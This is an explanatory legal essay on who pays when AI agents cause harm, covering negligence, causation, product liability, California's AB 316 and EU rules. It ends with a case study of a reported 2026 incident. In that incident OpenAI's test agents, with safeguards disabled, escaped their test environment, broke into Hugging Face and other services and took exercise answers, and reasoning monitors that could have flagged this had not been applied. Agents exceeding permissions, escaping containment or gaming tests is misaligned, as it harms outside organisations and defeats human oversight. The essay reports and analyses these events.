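Victims of a data breach are unlikely to win a negligence claim in English law. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer of the electronics chain Currys PC World sued after attackers infected its payment systems with malware. Mr Justice Saini struck out the negligence claim before trial. Deka Chambers' *The proper scope of the tort of misuse of private information* (2021) explains that he followed an earlier ruling against imposing a duty of care where data-protection law already sets the duties. A second, overlapping duty would be superfluous and could make a company liable for an indeterminate amount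 to an indeterminate class of people. The customer kept his claim under the data-protection statute.

He had also sued for misuse of private information and breach of confidence, two separate wrongs in English law. The judge rejected both because they require a positive act by the defendant. 5 Essex Chambers' *No Misuse of Private Information or Breach of Confidence* (2021) reports that the judge compared DSG to a homeowner who leaves a window unlocked and is then burgled. The travel company is in a weaker position than DSG here because its own system sent the passport details. Its customers could argue that sending an email is a positive act, and the company would answer that nobody there chose to send it.

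*Warren* also applies less clearly to a developer than to a retailer. A developer that processes none of the data has no statutory security duty, so a duty in negligence would not duplicate one. But the worry about indeterminate liability remains, and is probably greater, because one model may run inside thousands of companies' agents.

### How much care is enough

A defendant breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable person in its position would. The best-known attempt to make this precise comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of that precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Most precautions only reduce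 a risk, so the comparison for them uses the reduction in probability. A company should take a precaution if:

burden < (probability without it − probability with it) × loss

Suppose the travel company faces a 2% chance each year of a $5 million breach, and spending $10,000 to limit the agent's access would cut the chance to 1%. That would reduce the expected loss by (0.02 − 0.01) × $5,000,000 = $50,000. Because the precaution costs less than that, the company is negligent if it doesn't take it.

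Suppose that removing the remaining 1% would cost another $60,000 a year and prevent another $50,000 of expected loss. Negligence law requires only precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent, so the company need not spend the money. If the breach then happens, the company has not been negligent and its customers bear their own losses.

The calculation can be different for a vendor, which makes one product for many customers. Suppose it has 1,000 customers with the same $5 million exposure, and that requiring a person's approval for bulk emails by default would lower each customer's yearly risk by a tenth of a percentage point. That would prevent 1,000 × 0.001 × $5 million = $5 million of expected loss a year, and few software changes cost that much. The vendor's best argument would be that customers could have turned on the approval requirement themselves.

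Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, and judges generally ask juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done, not to apply a formula. English courts weigh much the same factors, also without a formula. In practice both sides argue about what comparable companies do. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, expects courts to look at how a company chose its vendor, tested the agent, monitored it, kept people in charge and responded to incidents. It also expects the standard to rise, so a deployment that seems reasonable now may later look careless. According to A&O Shearman, the UK taskforce thinks professionals are likely to be negligent if they skip checks on an untested provider, leave an AI's output unsupervised, or put confidential information into a system that does not keep it secure.

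Developers have more protection here. According to an essay in Noema, they are liable only if they omitted well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. A company that did all the standard training and testing would therefore probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This slightly overstates the law, because a court can find a whole industry negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried them at the time. But a claimant who challenges an industry's standard practice has to name a better precaution and show that it would have worked, and the developer usually holds the evidence for that.

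### Proving cause

Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. This test is easy to meet against the travel company, because narrower access would have prevented the mass leak. A claimant suing the developer has to show that a more carefully trained model would have sent the email to the right place.

A model's output varies from run to run, so experts might repeat the task many times. Suppose the model chose the wrong recipient in 30 of 10,000 runs, while a version with the missing safety training did so in 10. The probability that the developer's carelessness caused this particular error is then:

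(30 − 10) / 30 = 67%

That meets the usual standard of proof, which is "more likely than not". If the safer version had failed 20 times, the figure would be 33% and the claim would normally fail, even though carelessness had raised the risk by half. American courts have long used this kind of reasoning in toxic chemical cases. Applying it to an agent requires a working copy of the old model, a safer version to compare with it, and a full record of what the agent was doing. Defendants may hold all three.

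The UK taskforce accepts that simulations comparing different inputs or safeguards could help to prove cause. It also suggests, A&O Shearman reports, that courts can draw inferences in the claimant's favour where a defendant failed to keep records that would have settled the matter. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes another option, "material contribution", for cases where several careless parties contributed to a single harm and no contribution was necessary or sufficient on its own. It may then be enough that each party contributed materially. This would suit a breach in which broad permissions, a missing approval step and a badly trained model all played a part.

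Sometimes the claimant cannot even establish which agent acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a household assistant that copies itself seventeen times and consults other companies' agents. Someone's network then turns out to have been accessed illegally, and some of the agents no longer exist. They argue that the law needs a way to tie each action to a responsible person before anyone can allocate blame. The problem is smaller for the travel company, which has one agent, one mailbox and a sent message. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, says that courts need not always look inside the system. She argues that if a self-driving car goes through a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

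### Foreseeing the harm, and the outsider's crime

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. A defendant may therefore be liable even if nobody could have predicted exactly what the agent would do. A misdirected email, for example, is a highly foreseeable accident. Published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions also put every later deployer on notice. In the passage Pinsent Masons quotes, the UK taskforce similarly considers developers and deployers highly likely to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

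When an attacker has manipulated the agent, the defendant can also blame the attacker. Traditionally, a stranger's deliberate crime could break the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm. American courts make an exception where the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court held that the thieves' crime did not relieve the hospital group of its duty, because inadequate security had created the opportunity for theft. The same reasoning should apply to prompt injection, because it is a well-known risk of agents that read outside material.

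The UK taskforce is more protective of developers. It thinks someone who develops or deploys AI is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have stopped the misuse. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce draws a comparison with a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will commit crimes but is not responsible for them. The law firm doubts the comparison because misuse of a powerful model could do far more widespread damage.

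The knife comparison also fits some attacks better than others. It fits when a criminal buys an agent and uses it to break into companies. In a prompt injection, however, the owner is using the agent as intended, and an outsider turns it against the owner. The product has failed to do something its buyer expected, so its maker has less reason to treat the crime as someone else's responsibility.

### Which losses count

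A claimant who proves carelessness and causation can still lose because of the type of harm. Under the economic loss rule, negligence generally does not cover purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. The rule stops parties from using tort to escape the terms of their contracts and prevents one accident from producing unlimited claims. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that lost income during a nearby gas leak, because the leak had not damaged their property.

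Most costs of a data breach are financial in this sense. Say that $3 million of the travel company's $5 million is its own expenses and $2 million is owed to customers. If it sues the vendor for the $3 million, a court will probably limit it to what their contract allows. If it sues the developer, with which it has no contract, it may get nothing. The exceptions to this rule vary by state. In *Dittman*, the court allowed a claim for financial loss because the duty to protect the data existed independently of any contract. If an agent deletes records, the owner can argue that this is property damage, but courts have not agreed on whether data is property for this purpose.

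English law has a similar rule, with an exception where the defendant has assumed responsibility to the claimant. Distress alone also does not count as damage in negligence, as Local Government Lawyer notes in its report of *Warren*, even though it is the harm that people most often suffer after a leak.

American customers who sue in federal court must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury. The Supreme Court made this harder to show in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could claim damages over the false alerts. For the other 6,332, the error had stayed in TransUnion's files, and a risk of future harm was not enough by itself.

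The travel company did send its customers' details to someone else, which helps the customers show standing. But the Court also indicated that a disclosure generally counts only if somebody read it, so the customers might lack standing if nobody opened the email. Some federal appeals courts find standing when a thief or stranger has clearly seen the data. The Second Circuit accepted in *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023) that exposing a Social Security number to an unauthorised outsider was a concrete injury. Customers can also sue in state courts, which do not have to follow the federal rule. Companies suing each other rarely have trouble showing standing, since a company that has paid for an investigation has plainly lost money.

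### An agent compared with a rogue employee

If a clerk had emailed the passports, the travel company would also have faced a claim for vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every possible care. Deployers may hope to rely on the limits of that doctrine when an agent does something it was never supposed to do.

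The UK Supreme Court set out those limits in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020), a case about a data leak. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor with a grievance against the supermarket chain, was given the payroll data of its entire workforce to pass to the external auditors. He did so, but kept a copy, put it on a public file-sharing site and sent it to three newspapers. Some of the employees sued Morrisons. The lower courts held it vicariously liable, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Skelton's job had given him the opportunity to leak the data, but that was not enough to make Morrisons liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than his employer's business.

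A deployer could make the same argument, that it authorised the agent to answer customers, not to send passports to strangers. But the employer in *Morrison* avoided liability because its employee was pursuing a personal vendetta, and an agent that gets an address wrong has no personal motive. It is doing the deployer's business badly, and employers do pay when employees do that.

The UK taskforce concluded, as Mishcon de Reya reports, that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, because vicarious liability requires another legal person who committed the wrong. The *Morrison* defence is therefore irrelevant to a deployer in England. The claimant will allege that the deployer itself was careless in granting access or failing to supervise, and the deployer cannot answer that by showing that the agent exceeded its authority. Morrisons escaped liability only because the trial judge had also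 found that the company itself was not at fault.

The strange result is that a company that replaces a careless clerk with an error-prone agent is no longer automatically liable for the mistakes, and the victims must instead prove fault higher up in the company. Two rules reduce this problem for personal data. The GDPR already makes the controller prove that its security was adequate, and some organisations have "non-delegable" duties, such as a hospital's duty to its patients, under which they are liable even if they took all reasonable steps. A&O Shearman explains that a hospital trust could owe a patient compensation for a fault in a supplier's diagnostic tool and would then have to seek a contribution from the supplier.

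American law may close the gap more directly. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly hold designers or users vicariously liable for what AI agents do on their behalf, as employers are for their employees. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California has let job applicants pursue a discrimination claim against a software vendor on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Frankfurt Kurnit takes this as a sign that vendors, as well as deployers, can be directly liable.

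### California's ban on blaming the AI

In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. When he complained, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him.

California has since ruled out the argument by statute. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces its text. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute covers developers, vendors and deployers, and it is not limited to consumers' claims, so the travel company could rely on it against its vendor.

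The law changes less than its supporters sometimes suggest. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The Senate committee's analysis found no example of a defendant succeeding with this defence and stressed that claimants must still prove every element of their case. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI behaved, but the law as enacted expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

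A developer can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of error, or that the travel company was mostly to blame for opening its whole database, but it cannot argue that nobody is responsible because the agent made the error itself. Dividing blame among the companies is still difficult.

### Using the agent's log to place the blame

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes sorting harmful actions by how they relate to what a person asked for. In "pure tool use", a person controls each step, and ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. In "collaborative planning", a person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and a person acts on it. In "autonomous drift", the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

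To classify the harmful step, a court would ask four questions of the agent's log:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for instance by being irreversible or affecting outsiders, without anyone confirming it?

Yao tests this on a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The sponsorship was a means to the goal he had set, so this was collaborative planning. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor. Such a client chooses the result but not the method, and is not usually liable for the contractor's methods. So liability should fall on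 whoever built the agent without a spending limit or a confirmation step, although the user shares the blame if he knowingly gave it unlimited authority to make contracts.

For autonomous drift, Yao uses the "frolic" rule, under which an employer stops being liable when an employee abandons the job for his own purposes. The user would then no longer be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

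The four questions point to collaborative planning in the travel company's case. The company set the goal of answering customers, the agent had permission to open the records and send email, and it irreversibly sent information to an outsider without confirmation. Yao would blame the party that gave the agent unconstrained powers. In the Davos case, that was clearly someone other than the user. Here it could be the vendor, which designed the permissions, or the travel company, which chose them. The framework is most useful for protecting individuals who rely on agents they did not configure, and less useful in a dispute between two businesses that both helped configure the agent.

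The contractor analogy also has a weakness. A client usually isn't liable for harm a contractor causes because the victim can sue the contractor instead. An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so the analogy works only if the law treats some company as the contractor, which is the point in dispute.

Yao's suggestions on evidence are easier to accept. Companies would keep tamper-evident logs of prompts, tool calls and approvals, and a court could hold missing records against whoever controlled them. Logging is one of four parts of Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard. The others are confirmation before high-risk actions, honest display of uncertainty, and regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court outcomes, and that users may come to approve confirmation requests out of habit.

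### Dividing the bill

When several companies are at fault, a court or jury assigns each a share of the fault. Under "joint and several" liability, which the GDPR uses, any one of them can owe the victim the full amount, while under "several" liability each owes only its own share. The difference matters most when one defendant cannot pay.

Suppose a court finds the travel company 50% at fault, the vendor 30% and the developer 20%. The customers' damages are $2 million, and the vendor is bankrupt.

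| Rule | Travel company pays | Developer pays | Customers go without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint and several; the company sued bears the missing share | $1.6 million | $0.4 million | Nothing |
| Joint and several; solvent defendants split the missing share 5:2 | $1.43 million | $0.57 million | Nothing |
| Several only | $1 million | $0.4 million | $0.6 million |

Each of these rules applies in at least one American state, and some states mix them. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as fraud costs, but only several liability to non-economic losses such as distress. Some states also let a jury assign a share to a hacker whom nobody has caught. Where liability is only several, that share goes unpaid, so the customers recover less if the defendants succeed in blaming the hacker.

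In England, defendants responsible for the same damage are each liable for all of it. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 then lets the one that paid recover from the others whatever a court considers just and equitable.

The travel company's own fault also reduces what it can claim for itself. If it overcame the economic loss rule and sued the developer for its $3 million of expenses, an English court could cut the award in proportion to the company's share of responsibility. Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce's examples of such fault, such as ignoring the instructions and warnings supplied with an AI system or failing to step in when errors first appear. Such fault can never defeat a claim completely in England, but it can in many American states. In some of them, the travel company would recover nothing if it were 50% at fault. In a handful, including Virginia and Maryland, any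 fault generally bars a negligence claim.

A&O Shearman describes companies such as the vendor as the "squeezed middle". They face claims from customers and may be unable to pass the cost on to the model's developer, whose contract terms they had to accept.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability, the manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The European Union's new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can bring them under the new ones.

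The directive treats software as a product, whether the user installs it or reaches it over the internet, so the vendor is a manufacturer. The model's developer may also be liable, because a model built into the vendor's agent is a component. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a vendor that builds an exempt model into a product it sells is responsible for that product.

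A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Blycha and colleagues point out that the assessment takes account of reasonably foreseeable use and of the product's ability to go on learning after its sale. Several other provisions help claimants with exactly the problems that make negligence hard:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses.
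- It can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that one is likely.
- A manufacturer does not pay less because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.
- A contract cannot exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

These rules are of limited use after a data breach because the directive does not cover most of the typical losses. Only individuals can claim, so the travel company could not recover its costs under the directive. The directive adds the "destruction or corruption of data" to the older list of injury and property damage, but only for data that is not used for professional purposes. If an agent wiped someone's family photographs, that person could claim the cost of restoring them, unless a free backup existed. The directive would not cover the deletion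 of PocketOS's production database, one of the best-known accidents involving an agent, because the company used that data professionally.

A leak alone does not count as damage under the directive. The preamble distinguishes the destruction of data from leaks and breaches of data-protection rules, and it leaves privacy infringements and pure economic loss to other laws. The travel company's customers would have lost control of their passport details, but the data would not have been destroyed. A leak might count if it made someone ill, since the directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. Ordinary worry would fall far short of that, and the claimant would still have to link the illness to a defect in the agent.

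The EU had also planned a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but Mishcon de Reya notes that it has dropped the proposal. Europeans whose data is leaked therefore depend mainly on the compensation rules in the GDPR.

British customers have even less recourse. A&O Shearman says the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a car, not when a company supplies software alone. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, said in July 2025 that it would review how product liability law treats pure software.

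### Is software a product in the United States?

American product liability law comes mostly from state courts, which developed it for physical goods. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, defines a product as tangible personal property and extends the term to other things if people distribute and use them similarly. Software companies argue that they provide a service, or that a chatbot's output is speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product, although two readers had become seriously ill after relying on it. The court said that software that fails to produce its intended result might be different.

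In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida took that further in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge let product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A claim over an agent that emails a file to the wrong person would seem to concern design, because the complaint is about where the file went and not about any ideas in the email. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to allege that an agent lacked guardrails, did not require human approval for high-stakes actions, or was sold without being tested against foreseeable misuse.

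Treating an agent as a product would help claimants less than it might seem. Many states judge a design by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost, which is close to Hand's comparison. The economic loss rule also applies to product liability, so it is still an obstacle when a leak causes only financial loss. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, argues that gaps in negligence and product liability, together with contractual limits, distance the makers of AI from the harm it causes.

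### Should liability be strict?

Supporters of strict liability argue that negligence gives developers little reason to look for precautions that no claimant has thought of yet, because a developer that follows standard practice usually pays nothing for the harm that still occurs. If it had to pay for every breach its models caused, it would profit from finding those precautions. Victims would also no longer need to reconstruct how the developer trained its model.

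The best argument for keeping the fault requirement is that the deployer can often prevent a breach when the developer cannot. Only the travel company, for example, knew which records its agent needed to see. If the developer had to pay regardless of fault, the travel company would have less reason to restrict the agent's access. Blycha and colleagues add that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if companies could not manage or insure against the exposure.

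Courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI developers on their own. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that they probably would not do so under current law if they see AI as socially useful, and that negligence liability can still push companies to test better, as it has in computer security. American law does impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which *Insuring emerging risks* describes as unusual activities that remain highly risky even when people take reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Running a customer-support agent clearly does not meet that definition, but a developer's tests of an agent's hacking skills might.

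Fault seems the better rule between the companies when an agent misuses access that its deployer granted, because both could have prevented the harm and a court can compare what each did. The case for strict liability is much stronger when an agent breaks into the systems of an organisation that has never dealt with the agent's maker, because the victim could neither limit the agent's permissions nor inspect its logs.

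For leaked personal data, however, the definition of harm may matter more than the choice between strict liability and fault. The EU has chosen strict liability, but under its directive the travel company's customers still get no compensation for their leaked passport details.

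## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had not bought the agents or agreed to the test, and no contract between the two companies governed what the agents did. Hugging Face could therefore recover its losses only under the general law, or if OpenAI chose to pay.

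### What the agents reached

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had turned off some of the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents had left their closed test environment and taken answers to the exercises from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, attributed most of the activity to an internal research model. OpenAI had both trained and run the model, so there was no customer whose settings it could blame.

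Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI's disclosure, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets that appeared related to the test material, along with internal credentials, one database and some source-code repositories. The only customer records Hugging Face later found the agents had read were technical data about search queries. The break-in therefore seems to have exposed little personal data, although OpenAI says its agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

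Modal Labs, a cloud provider, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's agent had also accessed its systems. OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events and described a weekend of activity, while Dubach gives about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked for about two and a half days. The counts roughly agree, and the lengths probably differ because the accounts measure from different starting points. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents found leaked Hugging Face credentials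 on 10 July and got into its servers the next day.

OpenAI first said that its own security team had discovered the activity, whereas California says that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) largely reconciles the two accounts. OpenAI noticed an attack on its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that they had already been cancelled, and realised that the two incidents were the same. By then, Hugging Face had itself already stopped the intrusion.

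A court would also care about what OpenAI knew beforehand. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of this.

### What each company has paid

Hugging Face paid for its own clean-up. It fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on its own computers. Hugging Face does not seem to have published a total cost.

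In late July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the full record of the agents' actions. He made the request public after meeting OpenAI executives, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Delangue wanted the computing power for Hugging Face's community to build cyber defences. He was not claiming damages, although The Next Web presented the request as a bill in its headline, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The sum is about twenty times IBM's figure for the average cost of a breach.

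Delangue made a public request rather than sue, and Hugging Face does not appear to have sued since. TechSpot describes this as an attempt to make the incident a problem for the whole industry. There may also be a simpler financial reason, since after years of legal fees, a successful lawsuit would probably recover only Hugging Face's actual losses, which may be far below $100 million.

OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either part of the request when eWeek published *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. It had offered Hugging Face help with the forensic investigation and a place in its trusted access programme, which lets security teams use its models' cyber capabilities for defence. In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. These publications met part of the demand for disclosure,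 but OpenAI did not announce a $100 million contribution or any payment for the clean-up.

OpenAI's costs may well have been larger than Hugging Face's. In early August, OpenAI staff said they had used 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by specialised AI chips) to investigate. Experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued that computing time at $4 million to $15 million, or about $1.33 to $5 an hour. Forlini thinks $7 million is a reasonable guess, but notes that OpenAI may have diverted computing power from other research rather than bought more.

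The delay to research probably cost more, though nobody has published a figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the first interruption. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold on 26 August. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expected its handling of the incident to affect the share price.

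Such costs give a developer a reason to prevent the next break-in even if no court orders it to pay. But they depend on publicity and the developer's decision to stop work, and none of the money goes to the company its agents broke into.

### Could Hugging Face recover its costs in court?

Some security researchers dispute Delangue's description of the incident as the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent and blame human error in setting up the test environment. The Next Web argues that this distinction decides what OpenAI owes, because one company's mistake calls for an apology and not a fund for the industry. In a negligence case, however, human error would weaken OpenAI's defence, because an engineer's mistake is easy to present as carelessness. OpenAI could more easily argue that it took reasonable care if the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, which it says they did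 exploit.

OpenAI's August statement contains useful evidence for a claimant. OpenAI already used software to monitor the reasoning that models write out while they work, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI found that the latest version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A claimant could therefore name a precaution and show that it would probably have worked, although OpenAI could reply that it had improved the software since the breach. The economic loss rule could still defeat the claim, because most of Hugging Face's known costs are financial.

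The **Computer Fraud and Abuse Act** (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, could avoid that problem. It allows victims to sue as well as prosecutors to bring charges, and its definition of loss expressly includes the cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out what a claimant must show in a typical civil case. The defendant must have:

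- intentionally accessed a computer
- lacked authorisation or gone beyond it
- obtained information by doing so
- accessed a "protected computer", which covers practically any computer connected to the internet
- caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year

Hugging Face could probably prove every element of a claim under the Act except intent. OpenAI says it never meant the agents to leave the test environment. Cohen and colleagues point out that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion. They propose relying on the Act's provision covering anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to run a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside.

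This argument is incomplete because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. In both precedents cited for it, the defendants meant to reach the computers, even if they did not mean to harm them. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and caused more damage than he intended. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge allowed a claim over a remote software update that had allegedly damaged a car's systems. By contrast, OpenAI says nobody at the company meant to reach Hugging Face.

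A claimant would do better to look for an employee who knew what was happening. Courts often treat people as intending a result if they knew it was practically certain. If staff knew that the agents kept escaping and would almost certainly enter other companies' computers, restarting the tests might count as intentional access. The sightings in May support this argument, but they probably aren't enough on their own, because evidence that OpenAI missed the warning signs suggests negligence rather than intent.

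The Act also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face could not sue under it simply by arguing that OpenAI had trained a bad model. A civil claim must normally begin within two years of the intrusion or the discovery of the damage, so Hugging Face still has time to bring one.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in a less dramatic case of unwanted access. The AI company Perplexity offers a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had refused to allow this and had obtained a temporary court order against Perplexity.

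The appeals court cancelled the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) attributes the outcome to the product's design. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers, and that the assistant, "however advanced", was a tool and not a person.

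The ruling gives some protection to companies whose agents work through a customer's computer at the customer's request. It was about a temporary order, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA and a similar California law. It left contract and tort claims open. The court also accepted that the answer might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts another company's servers directly.

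OpenAI's case differs on both points. No customer had asked the agents to visit Hugging Face, and they ran on OpenAI's own research systems, not in a customer's browser. OpenAI would therefore have trouble arguing that somebody else had accessed the servers.

However, describing an agent as a tool may help OpenAI on the question of intent. OpenAI has published excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, including one in which an agent describes the access to Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". That would be powerful evidence if an employee had written it. But the Act requires intent from a person, so if the agent is only a tool, its output cannot count as that intent, and a claimant still has to show that someone on OpenAI's staff had it.

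The ruling could also move some risk to deployers. If the person directing an agent counts as the one accessing a website, a business that sends an agent to a competitor's site may be liable for that access. The judges read the Act narrowly partly because they worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal liability. A June 2026 executive order directs the US attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI for illegal access, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent.

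### The states' response

State governments have put more public legal pressure on OpenAI than Hugging Face has. In August, 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes. Alabama then ordered the company to hand over information, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A nonprofit sued OpenAI in September.

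California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The first of his two claims is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community. He argues that such experiments endanger any computer connected to the internet and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI might answer that a break-in at one company is not an injury to the public.

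The state answers that objection by pointing to a pattern, alleging that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier cases from the complaint, involving the software repository RubyGems, a German website and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The number alone does not show how serious the incidents were, and the state complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of all of them.

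The second claim is unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public. The state alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant monitoring while knowing its safeguards were inadequate. It wants a court to make the company change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation.

The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If each loss of control counted once, 80 incidents would cost:

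80 × $2,500 = $200,000

That is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In a 2022 case about surgical mesh, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, or $1,250 for each of roughly 242,000 misleading communications. OpenAI's financial risk therefore comes mainly from what it told the public about its testing, and much less from the number of systems its agents entered.

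OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he also pointed to the company's published investigations, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office. The lawsuit may look unfair because competitors have the same problem, but that is a weak legal defence, since a danger that every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. No court appears to have ruled on California's claims by early December.

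### Penalties do not repay the victims

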